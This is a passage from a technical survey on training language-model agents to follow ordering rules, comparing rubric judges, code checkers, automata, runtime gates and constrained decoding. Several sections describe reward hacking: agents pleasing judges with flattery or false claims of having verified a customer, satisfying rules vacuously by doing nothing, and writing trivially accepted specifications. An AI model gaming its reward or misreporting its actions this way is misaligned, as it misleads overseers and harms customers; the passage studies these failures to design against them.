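When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, a difference of 100 percentage points. When the model saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the difference was 69 points. This supports adding an explicit item about order to a rubric instead of hoping that the judge will notice a mistake.

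The result depends on the model, because an eight-billion-parameter judge flagged all 100 correct runs. With only 100 runs, the larger judge's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters in training. If all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group obey the rule and are otherwise equally good, a program gives them equal scores and the rule has no effect. Assuming independent errors, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% wrongly penalises at least one rollout in 15% of such groups, and a judge with a rate of 3.6% does so in 44%. If the judge penalises exactly one, GRPO discourages that rollout as strongly as it would a real violation.

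Mohammadi's rule-checking program caught all 50 skipped eligibility checks without a false alarm, and the larger judge only matched it on this fault. But programs can be too strict. Another of his rules, which required a fixed sequence of tools, caught every run in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that his main program had accepted.

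### Why developers still choose rubrics

Rubrics are cheap to write. Zhang and colleagues had a language model derive a checklist from each recorded conversation for about $0.10, or roughly $800 for 8,000 conversations. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked as well as rubrics written by people. The rubrics also needed little careful weighting, since a version without importance labels scored 38.8% and the full rubric scored 37.2%.

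Ease of writing can't fully explain the preference for rubrics, because language models also write correct reward machines most of the time when the events are simple. A rubric's greater advantage is that the judge can act as the labeller for almost any criterion written in English. A developer can add "explains why only a partial correction is safe" to a medical rubric, and the judge will apply it without an exact definition. Like preference training, the method therefore works for almost every kind of task.

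This flexibility matters little for "no refund before verification", which involves only two events, both recorded in the tool log. A developer who already has a rubric pipeline may still add the rule as another English item, because that takes one sentence, whereas an automaton needs separate software. Developers probably neglect temporal rules more because rubrics are convenient in this way than because the rules themselves fail.

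### What a judge costs in training

Every rubric item needs a verdict on every rollout. A run of DeepSeek's size would need about 40 million verdicts if its rubrics averaged 7.5 items. One call to the judge can return verdicts on a whole rubric, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) reduces the number of requests by selecting the most informative items. Running a small automaton over a tool log takes almost no compute by comparison.

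The more serious problem is that the model can learn to please the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Training can raise J by raising B, for instance through long answers, flattery or assurances that the response meets the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models produced wordy evaluations of their own answers that misled the judge. A refund agent could similarly write "Having verified your identity, I have issued your refund" without having verified anything. A careless judge might believe it, but an automaton that reads the tool log would be unaffected.

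*Rubric Dropout* detects this problem by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise further and further above the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting its judge. A constant difference could just mean that one judge is more lenient. To reduce the problem, the paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such measures don't fix faults in the rubric itself, and tries to fix those before training begins. Leaving out items also makes it harder to enforce an absolute rule, because an agent that pays too early is not penalized when the item about the order of actions is missing.

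In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the judge's role instead. They trained a model that answers questions about images, and sorted the rubric items by whether a program could check them. For a checkable item, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. The judge scores only the remaining items. If the response fails an essential item, the whole reward is zero, so good style can't make up for a wrong answer. Across 15 benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. In separate checks, the programs also reduced the number of bad responses that received credit.

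The same arrangement would suit the refund agent. Yu and colleagues require the program to check an extracted value, never a judgement the language model has already made, so the input would have to be the list of tool calls rather than the statement "verified first: yes". Their programs compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image, but not the order of events. A small automaton or a few lines of ordinary code could check the order, while the judge would still assess whether the agent was polite.

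## Code checkers and run-time blocking as cheaper uses of a formal rule

A company that can state "no refund before verification" exactly, and whose tool log records both events, has nearly everything a temporal reward requires. It still has little reason to write the rule in temporal logic and train on it, because it can use the same rule in two easier ways. A programmer can write the check in ordinary code and use the result as the reward, or a program can block a premature refund when the agent attempts it, which requires no training.

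### Format rewards from DeepSeek-R1 onward

Rewards for producing output in a set order spread after January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* described a format reward. The prompt asked the model to reason inside think tags and then answer inside answer tags. One program rewarded correct answers, another rewarded reasoning inside its tags, and the two rewards had equal weight. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit one during large-scale training.

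Later projects use similar programs, which differ in how much order they check:

- *A²TGPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, requires a think block and an answer block but doesn't check which comes first.
- *SATQuest* (2025) adapts two functions from the public Open-R1 library. One pays a quarter of a point for each of four tags that appears exactly once, in any order. The other uses a regular expression, a standard notation for text patterns, to find a think block followed by an answer block.
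- *GDPO* (2026) pays 1 if all the required fields of a tool-calling response appear in the correct order, and 0 otherwise.
- *Video-FLAIR* (2026) requires the whole response to match a single regular expression, which fixes the order of its parts.
- *Plan Before Search* (2026) requires a think block immediately before every search. With one block per step, t for "think" and s for "search", this is ¬s ∧ G(X s → t).

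### An automaton written in Python

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions using a search engine. The agent thinks, then either searches or answers. After a search, the results appear in an information block, and the agent thinks again.

Their appendix prints the program that checks this format. It is a loop with a variable named `state`, which takes nine values and changes at each tag. Four of the values mean that the program is in the middle of a block. If a complete block counts as one step, five states remain:

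| State | think | search | information | answer | If the rollout ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | after think | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| after think | reject | after search | reject | end | reject |
| after search | reject | reject | after information | reject | reject |
| after information | after think | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| end | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept |

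This is a finite automaton like the one for refunds. With i for "information" and a for "answer", it accepts exactly the sequences that match the regular expression t(sit)\*a, where the star means "any number of times". LTLf can express the same rule:

t ∧ G(t → X(s ∨ a)) ∧ G(s → X i) ∧ G(i → X t) ∧ G(a → ¬X true).

The last part says that nothing follows an answer.

The program also checks that each kind of tag opens as often as it closes. A finite automaton can't do this in general, but the check is redundant here, because the loop reaches its final state only if every block closes before the next one opens.

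An agent can pass this check vacuously too, either by answering after its first think block without ever searching or by leaving every think block empty. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which uses a format reward for mathematics, deducts 0.6 for an empty reasoning block.

### What the format reward did for search agents

Jin and colleagues combined the check with the correctness of the answer, using a weight λ:

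| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

λ was 0.4 for models with seven billion parameters and 0.2 for the others. All were versions of Qwen2.5, either "base" (trained only to continue text) or "instruct" (also trained to follow instructions). The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with the format reward added.

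| Size and algorithm | Base, answer only | Base, with format | Instruct, answer only | Instruct, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.433 | 0.456 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

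Jin and colleagues' results support their conclusion that the format reward especially helps base models, which gained 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for instruct models. The results do not support their conclusion that the reward consistently improves performance, because scores rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four, three of which involved instruct models.

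In the three-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO, most of the improvement came from questions that require combining several facts. Its score on one such set, Bamboogle, rose from 0.088 to 0.323, while on the simpler Natural Questions it rose only from 0.406 to 0.428. The format reward apparently taught the model to operate the search tool, since a badly formatted query returns nothing, so a model that already follows the prompt's instructions has less to learn from that reward.

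*InftyThink+* (2026) uses this reasoning to justify omitting a format reward. Its model works in rounds, and a parser builds each round's prompt from the previous output. A malformed output stops the process, so the task reward already penalises it. This works only if the model sometimes gets the format right by itself, and the smaller base models in Jin and colleagues' study may have done so too rarely.

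A larger format weight λ made training converge faster, but a very small λ had no effect and a very large one hurt the final score, which Jin and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the format. When λ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the right format earns more than a correct answer in the wrong one. Other projects also limit the format reward. *Structure Over Scale* caps its format bonus at 0.75, compared with 1 for a correct answer. *CAS* (2026), another search agent, uses the same four reward values as Jin and colleagues, with λ = 0.2, plus 0.1 for a wrong answer that is at least inside its tags.

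Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding useful intermediate steps. If the final answer was wrong but the format was right and the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, the agent received an extra reward of 0.1. The average score fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the other. They suggest that the agent already learns to search well from the reward for the answer, because a good search leads to a correct answer. The same could be true of many useful intermediate steps in other tasks, but not of verifying a customer, which does not help the agent complete the refund.

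### Whether a format reward counts as a temporal specification

Regular expressions are a formal language, so *Video-FLAIR*'s pattern qualifies as a temporal specification, although its "events" are only parts of a text. Jin and colleagues' rule covers more than layout, since each search block is a real call to a search engine, but they state the rule only in the program that checks it. That program does what a reward machine does, but it isn't based on a specification written in a logic.

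Language-model training has therefore included automata that check order since 2025, though developers usually don't call them automata. Rewards for order are rarely stated in a temporal logic, and they rarely govern consequential actions such as refunds. When developers need to reward order, they write the check in ordinary code, as with Pyatkin and colleagues' instruction checks.

### The refund rule as a formula and as code

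The rule ¬r W v takes eight lines of Python:

```python
def no_refund_before_verification(calls):
    verified = False
    for call in calls:
        if call == "verify":
            verified = True
        elif call == "refund" and not verified:
            return False
    return True
```

The variable `verified` distinguishes the automaton's first two states, and `return False` corresponds to the third. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) similarly translates an automaton that forbids sending messages after reading a file into one two-valued variable and three short commands. For G(r → F c), a similar function would set a variable `awaiting` at each refund, clear it at each confirmation, and return `not awaiting` at the end.

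Most programmers can read this code and extend it with amounts, dates or customer numbers. The formula is shorter, but using it requires a labeller, a translator and someone who knows the difference between the operators W and U. In exchange, it offers three things that the code doesn't provide automatically.

One is a verdict on unfinished traces. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must send nothing after closing an account, G(k → G ¬c), where k is "the agent has just closed the account". After v-r-k, the agent has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer confirm the refund without breaking one. In the combined automaton, no accepting state is reachable from that point. The Python function for confirmations returns `False` after v-r-k, but it also returns `False` after v-r, when the agent could still confirm the refund.

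Another use is checking whether rules conflict. If the fraud team requires ¬r W v and another team requires ¬v W r because it wants to ask for documents only after paying, an agent can obey both only by never verifying anyone and never paying a refund. A reward for obeying both rules would train the agent to do neither. A program can detect the conflict by searching the combined automaton for an accepted trace that contains a refund and finding none. For small rules, brute force also works, since a short loop can run both Python functions on all 1,092 traces of one to six events made up of v, r and c.

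The last and least distinctive advantage of formal rules is that they can be combined. Schneider shows that several monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their rules, but Python's `and` also combines the results of two functions. Logic has an advantage only when someone wants to analyse the combination before running it.

GRPO doesn't need verdicts on unfinished traces or a consistency check, since the function already scores each finished rollout. Early verdicts could save computation by ending rollouts that are certain to fail, and checking the rules for consistency before training could prevent a serious mistake, but a developer with three or four simple rules can manage without either. A program that has to stop an action before it happens does need verdicts on unfinished traces.

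### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding applies this idea to the text itself. Before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and removes the rest. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of Z, an allowed token with probability p gets the new probability p/Z. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and the grammar forbids the last, the other two rise to 0.5 each. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes how current systems do this efficiently with finite-state machines and parsers. Automata are therefore already in regular use with language models during generation.

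Earlier studies found that such constraints made models reason worse. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) trace most of that loss to differences in prompts and output formats. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the correct answer, masking can't make that answer less likely. The answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, and masking divides each of them by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. In their experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or improved accuracy under equal conditions. Rules that excluded impossible answers helped most consistently, by up to 17.4%.

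The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning, which help or hurt depending on which lines of thought they exclude. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may produce a wrong answer in a valid format, which is harder to notice than a malformed one. Computing time also varies. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting on one set of mathematics problems, but no longer than plain prompting on another.

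Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, turns blocking into an argument against training on the rule. If a program will remove invalid tokens anyway, the model needn't learn to avoid them. For a correct next token y and a set S of allowed tokens, the usual training loss splits into two parts:

−log p(y) = −log p(S) − log(p(y)/p(S)).

Kim drops the first part, which penalises probability on forbidden tokens. He tested this on an artificial programming language in which 12 of 61 variable names were available at each point. Small models trained without the first part predicted the next name more accurately than ordinary models of the same size, even when the mask was also applied to the ordinary models at test time. The experiment is small and involves next-token prediction rather than reinforcement learning, but the principle carries over to the refund agent. If a gate always stops premature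 refunds, penalising them uses training effort to prevent something the gate already prevents.

### Why a gate can't make something happen

The principle holds only for rules that a gate can enforce. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule, without knowing what it will do next. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where any violation becomes certain at a specific step. "No refund before verification" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a premature refund can undo the violation.

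"Every refund is later confirmed" is a liveness property, a rule that something must eventually happen, and it stays undecided until the run ends. Since a run may stop at any point, a monitor can guarantee the rule only by preventing every situation in which stopping would violate it. The trace v-r is such a situation because its refund has not yet been confirmed, so the gate would have to block all refunds. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) restates this limit for AI agents, and *Runtime Consultants* (2025) notes that it also applies to shields, which correct a system's actions as it runs.

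A designer can get part of the way by rewriting the rule. Schneider points out that a rule against waiting forever becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. The designer can also treat ending the conversation as an action, d, and require

G(r → (¬d W c)).

After a refund, the agent must not end the conversation until it has sent the confirmation. A gate can enforce this by blocking the agent from finishing, but it can't make the agent send the confirmation. An agent that doesn't understand what is missing may try other things until its time runs out. The software could send a standard confirmation itself, but then the agent is no longer doing that part of the task.

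### Gates on tool calls

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a gate of this kind. Claude Opus 5 translates a company's manual into LTL formulas and separate constraints on the arguments of tool calls. One manual says that an employee must check the distance before booking travel, which becomes

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) W distance checked,

the same form as the refund rule. A program then treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment. For every state, it works out which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, the program blocks it, cites the rule and suggests a call that would help. It refuses to let the agent finish while a duty is open, though only up to a fixed number of calls, 25 in one benchmark.

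The suggestions matter because blocking alone can leave an agent stuck. In one task, a user asked for a business-class seat that the manual didn't allow. A rule-based gate without suggestions blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. Another gate, which relied on a language model's judgement, misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

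Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent followed the manual in all five attempts. On a set of banking tasks, their gate raised Gemma 4's score from 33% to 80% and the stronger Qwen3.6's from 82% to 90%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to only 40%, so a gate does not guarantee success. Running costs are low because the labeller, a language model that interprets requests and free-text tool results, costs at most 1.2 US cents per task. Translating the manual is the weaker point, since it requires a strong model and the result is not guaranteed to be correct. The gate also does not check anything the agent says to a customer.

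Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, go further and hide the forbidden tools. Their customer-support agent follows a company's procedure, represented as a state machine. In each state, the language model receives only the instructions and tools for the current task, and a program picks the next state from the tools' results. For example, the agent has no access to the refund tool until it has verified the customer.

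They compared this agent with one that received the entire procedure in a single prompt, using 703 simulated conversations. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, superfluous or out of order, and otherwise earned the share of arguments that were correct. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.564 to 0.717 with the state machine. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.649 with it, more than GPT-4o without it. In conversations without complications, both designs scored 0.87 with GPT-4o. The state machine did better when a tool failed (0.86 against 0.51) or the customer left out information (0.53 against 0.31). The comparison favours the state machine somewhat, because the graph that guides it also defines the correct sequence of calls. These models are old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

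Observe.AI, the company behind the study, uses this design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day. At that volume, even if training reduced violations to one in 10,000 calls, the agent would still break the rule about four times a week. A gate with an accurate log would block every violation. For a company that cares about an absolute rule, this reliability is a better reason to choose blocking than its lower cost.

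Blocking also has drawbacks. Every system that uses the agent needs the gate, and somebody has to model the procedure precisely, which Balaji and colleagues name as a limitation of their design. An overly strict rule stops useful work. Even a correct block wastes a step if the agent should have verified the customer first.

### Training inside the constraint

A model that was not trained under a constraint can produce bad output when the constraint is imposed. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that would normally call an event a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar allows neither word. The model has to choose among words it assigns low probability, so it picks "real" and continues with "disaster". Each token is valid, but the sentence means the opposite of what it should.

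The solution is to train with the mask switched on. For each input, the model produces three sampled outputs and one from beam search, a method that tracks several candidate sentences at once. All four obey the grammar, so a reward for obeying it would be the same for each and give the model nothing to learn from. The reward instead comes from a frozen copy of the model, so training needs no correct answers. The copy measures how likely the output is given the input and how well it could reconstruct the input from the output.

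Tuccio and colleagues tested this on translation into sign-language notation, classification of scientific papers and recognition of names, with Llama models of three sizes. Training raised scores in all nine combinations of task and model size, by an average of 9.8 points over an untrained model that picks the most likely allowed token at each step. The largest gain was on sign-language notation, where the smallest model's score rose from 0.342 to 0.570. Both parts of the reward were necessary. With only the reconstruction part, the largest model's score for recognising names fell from 0.752 to 0.597. Beam search without any training still did better on that task, by margins that ranged from slight to clear, but used about three times as much computation for generation. Training also ties the model to one grammar, so it must be retrained when the rules change, whereas a gate only needs to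 be edited.

A developer could train the refund agent in the same way by putting the gate into the training environment. The refund tool would return an error until the agent had verified the customer, so an ordinary reward for solving the customer's problem would favour agents that verify. The temporal rule would shape training without being part of the reward. But an agent that tried the refund first, received the error and then verified the customer would earn just as much, unless the reward also penalised failed calls. If a company later connected that agent to a refund tool without the gate, its first attempt would issue a refund before it had verified the customer.

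## Language-model tasks that could use automaton rewards

The explanations so far also show where an automaton reward would be useful. A task suits one if it meets six conditions:

1. Software logs the events that the rule mentions. Otherwise a labeller has to find them in prose, and its errors enter the reward.
2. The rule concerns order or recurrence. A check on the finished product can handle most other rules.
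3. Someone can state the rule before training starts.
4. A breach matters even when the outcome is right. If it doesn't, a reward for the outcome is enough.
5. Blocking at run time is not enough, either because the agent has to do something that a gate can't do for it or because a blocked agent gets stuck.
6. The untrained model sometimes complies. If it never does, every rollout in a GRPO group may get the same score and teach the model nothing.

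A model can learn even if it complies only occasionally, since a single compliant rollout in a group gives a training signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that code meets its stated contract. The model's average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 at the final checkpoint.

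The next table applies the conditions to seven kinds of task. The entries are judgements about one typical rule for each kind, so a particular company's task may differ.

| Task and typical rule | Logged | About order | Known in advance | Breach matters | Gate not enough | Sometimes obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated customer service: give a required notice before asking the customer to confirm | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
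| Hardware design: acknowledge every request within three clock cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coding agents: run the tests after the last edit | yes | yes | yes | rarely | rarely | yes |
| Search agents: open a page before citing it | yes | yes | yes | partly | rarely | yes |
| Planning and text games: find the key before opening the door | yes | yes | usually | no | no | varies |
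| Clinical interviews: learn about allergies before recommending a drug | no | yes | mostly | yes | yes | probably |
| Essays: answer every objection raised | no | partly | partly | rarely | yes | yes |

For coding agents, the rule G(edit → F test) requires that every edit is eventually followed by a test run. It has the same form as "every refund is later confirmed", and the log contains both edits and test runs. But the developer can run the tests on the final code, so skipping them does no harm if the code works. Order matters more for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data before backing it up, and a gate can block those before they run.

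A rule could require a search agent to open a page before citing it. An agent that cites an unopened page may be right by luck, and readers cannot tell. Training on the rule is less necessary because a program can check the finished report against the log and return it to the agent if it breaks the rule. A second rule is also needed to require citations, because a report with none satisfies the first.

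Games usually enforce the order in which steps must be done. For example, a locked door stays shut until the player has the key, so an agent can't win by breaking that rule. An automaton therefore mainly provides partial credit for intermediate steps, which other programs can also do.

In a clinical interview, recommending a drug without asking about allergies is dangerous even if the patient turns out to have none. Both events are hard to label because they happen in conversation. If the agent prescribes through an ordering tool, the prescription becomes a logged event, and a labeller only has to decide whether the agent has asked about allergies by that point. Essays are the poorest fit because they fully meet only the last two conditions.

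### Regulated customer service

Regulators often prescribe how a company must handle a request as well as what the result should be. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank customer can report an error orally. If the bank wants written confirmation, it must say so then and give the address for sending it. Two agents could file identical disputes even though only one gave the customer this notice.

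*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 120 tasks built around such cases, with 20 tasks in each of six domains. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses business tools. The researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulatory materials and merged duplicates into 53 rule cards. Each card links a legal provision to the evidence that should appear in the record and a check for that evidence. For the bank notice, the check is that the agent gives it before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute. If n means "the agent has just given the notice" and k means "the agent has just asked for confirmation", the check is ¬k W n, which has the same form as the refund rule.

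Each run gets two verdicts, one on the outcome and one on the process. For the outcome, a program compares the final business records with the expected result. For the process, another program checks the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. A language-model judge then uses a checklist to look for faults in what the agent said, such as unsupported promises. The run fails on process if it fails any of these process checks.

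Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 of them (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process check.

| Domain | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

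A reward based only on the outcome would have given full marks to 466 runs with a faulty process, four-fifths of all the runs it would have rewarded. A right outcome is therefore poor evidence of a right process. These figures don't mean that agents broke most of the rules, because the grading is strict and treats a run with one minor fault the same as a run with ten serious ones.

An automaton could have caught only some of these faults. The judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs, and the other 137 (29%) broke at least one rule that the program checks. The share that broke an ordering rule is smaller, because the program also checks permissions and matching details. Forty-seven of the runs broke an ordering rule for insurance that requires reading the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority. A developer training on these tasks would therefore need a judge as well as an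 automaton.

The judge would be the weaker part of that reward. It agreed with an expert on 88% of 120 runs, but the expert rejected 10 of the 33 runs that the judge passed. The researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

CXBench also shows that a gate can leave many process errors unprevented. By default, the software submits a request only after the customer has confirmed the draft, so the agent can't submit too early. GPT-5.4 still reached the right outcome through a faulty process in 43% of its runs. When the agent could submit requests itself, and the grading left out the checks on submission, its full success rate was 18.3% instead of 20.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. A stricter gate could hide the draft until the agent had recorded the notice, but it couldn't make the agent explain the notice properly.

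The untrained models complied often enough to provide successes to learn from. Their full-success rates ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 21.7% for GLM-5.1. If every run had the overall 13.8% chance of full success, 91% of groups of 16 runs would contain at least one, but at the 2.1% rate for healthcare, only 29% would. The real shares must be lower, because successes cluster on the easier tasks. Yu and colleagues write the two verdicts as a pair of rewards but use them only for evaluation, so the benchmark doesn't show whether training on them would work.

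### Hardware design

Chip designers already write temporal specifications as part of their job. They describe a circuit in code, at what they call the register-transfer level (RTL), and state its intended behaviour in assertions. According to Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, about 80% of projects that use assertions write them in the language SystemVerilog. Two examples come from *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The assertion `req |-> ack` requires a circuit to acknowledge a request in the same clock cycle, and `req |-> ##[1:3] ack` requires it one to three cycles later. In temporal logic, the second is

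G(req → X(ack ∨ X(ack ∨ X ack))).

Hardware has neither of free text's labelling problems, because the clock divides a run into steps and each signal is a proposition that is true or false at every step. A model checker can test a design against an assertion, including on rare inputs that a simulation would miss.

Zou and colleagues trained a language model to translate English requirements into temporal assertions, not to write designs. As the reward, they used a model checker's verdict on whether the model's assertion and a reference assertion implied each other.

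| Verdict on the model's assertion | Reward |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 1 |
| Weaker than the reference | 0.6 |
| Stronger than the reference | 0.4 |
| Valid syntax, but the checker can't decide | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The gains from GRPO were modest. In the best of eight configurations, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 74.7% on 79 tasks written by people and from 83.3% to 83.7% on 300 machine-generated ones. No configuration improved on the starting model when the human-written tasks were scored by the training checker, which is stricter. Zou and colleagues got better results, 78.8% and 87.0%, by using the verdicts to decide which of the model's answers a larger teacher model should guide, and how strongly. The confidence intervals of neighbouring methods overlap.

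The experiment also provides little evidence about learning temporal rules in particular. Of the 79 human-written tasks, 62 involve no temporal operator. The checker also can't handle open-ended "eventually" assertions, so a correct assertion of this kind received the same 0.15 as a wrong one with valid syntax.

Developers who train models to write designs or tests use other rewards. *EARL* (2025) describes a reward that checks a generated design's syntax, then its interface, and then whether the design behaves like a reference design. In *CovR*, Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026) trained a model to write test inputs and rewarded it for how much of a circuit's code the tests exercised. No published training run appears to reward a generated design for satisfying temporal assertions.

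One likely reason assertions are rarely used to train models on circuit design is that training sets come with reference designs. Checking a circuit against a reference covers its whole behaviour, while a handful of assertions covers only part of it. A new chip has no reference, so assertions might be the best available reward there.

A model checker's verdicts already help language models write hardware designs without training. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a correct design for 12.2% of tasks from OR1200, an open processor. Adding model-written assertions to the specification raised this to 29.3%, and letting the model also revise its designs using counterexamples from the checker raised it to 40.2%. Using the same verdicts as a GRPO reward would be a natural next experiment.

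Such a reward would have to guard against vacuous satisfaction. If `req` is an internal signal, a design can satisfy the assertion by never raising the signal. If `req` is an input to the circuit, the model checker supplies the requests, so the design can't avoid them.

### Scoring three refund rules

The refund agent shows how this problem arises and what a designer can do about it. Suppose every customer in the training set is owed a refund, and the reward combines three rules of equal weight:

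- no refund before verification, ¬r W v;
- every refund is later confirmed, G(r → F c);
- a refund is issued, F r.

In the empty trace, none of the three events happens. (LTLf needs at least one step, which the "end" step from the reward machine provides.)

| Trace | No refund before verification | Every refund confirmed | A refund issued | All-or-nothing score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
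| v-r-c | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| r-v-c | no | yes | yes | 0 | 2/3 |
| v-r | yes | no | yes | 0 | 2/3 |
| empty | yes | yes | no | 0 | 2/3 |

Under weighted scoring, an agent that does nothing gets the same reward as one that pays a stranger. The idle agent gets two-thirds of the reward from rules about refunds, which it satisfies vacuously because it never issues a refund.

A group of r-v-c, v-r and the empty trace gets no signal from either method because all the scores are equal, even though partial credit was supposed to help when no rollout is perfect. The weighted score can even push the model toward doing nothing. Suppose that in six of eight rollouts the agent pays immediately and neither verifies nor confirms, which scores 1/3, and in the other two it does nothing, which scores 2/3. GRPO gives the idle rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If training continues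 until the model does nothing in every rollout, all scores are equal again and the reward no longer changes the model.

All-or-nothing scoring avoids this trap and is the better choice when the model already succeeds now and then. When it rarely does, the designer needs partial credit that ranks the failures sensibly. Most companies would probably rank an unconfirmed refund above doing nothing, and doing nothing above an unverified refund. Two changes achieve this:

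| Trace | Equal weights | Weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 | Credit only after a refund, −1 for a premature one |
|---|---|---|---|
| v-r-c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v-r | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| empty | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| r-v-c | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1 |
| r | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |

The unequal weights follow the order of the rules in the list above. They rank the traces correctly but still reward the idle agent for vacuous satisfaction. The last column removes that reward by counting the first two rules only if a refund takes place. This change also requires the penalty. Without the penalty, r-v-c would keep its 2/3 while the idle agent dropped to 0, and training would favour paying strangers over doing nothing.

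Researchers who train models to write program specifications have met the same problem. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model earned its reward by writing weak specifications that the verifier accepted trivially, so the researchers added a reward based on how one specification logically contains another. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, which gives no reward to empty statements such as `ensures true`. Without it, an empty statement that passes could score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

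Both remedies for the refund agent also work only if the third rule is right. A real company owes refunds to only some of its customers, and an agent trained on F r ("eventually issue a refund") for everyone would learn to refund everyone. For customers who aren't owed a refund, the rule should be G ¬r ("never issue a refund"). The training data therefore has to record who is owed a refund, because the temporal rules don't contain that information about the outcome.

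### The cost of writing rules

Once somebody has written a rule, a program can apply it to millions of rollouts with very little compute. Most of the effort goes into getting the rule right. Balaji and colleagues estimate that writing ten support procedures by hand for their benchmark would take weeks of experts' time. A language model drafted ten in under an hour, but five contact-centre workers unanimously approved only four. Some of the other six may have been logically sound, because the reviewers also judged whether each procedure was suitably difficult for a benchmark.

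Expert review also leaves some rules in doubt. Three software engineers reviewed each of CXBench's rule mappings, which Yu and colleagues say is no substitute for legal validation. The insurance rule that failed so often comes from a company workflow, and the regulations they cite don't explicitly require the order it enforces. A questionable rule distorts the score when used in a benchmark, but when used as a reward it changes how the agent treats every customer.

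A language model can also translate single rules from English into temporal logic. The error rates vary enormously.

| Translator | Test | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | Signal temporal logic, which adds time limits | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | LTL | 50% to 65%, depending on difficulty |
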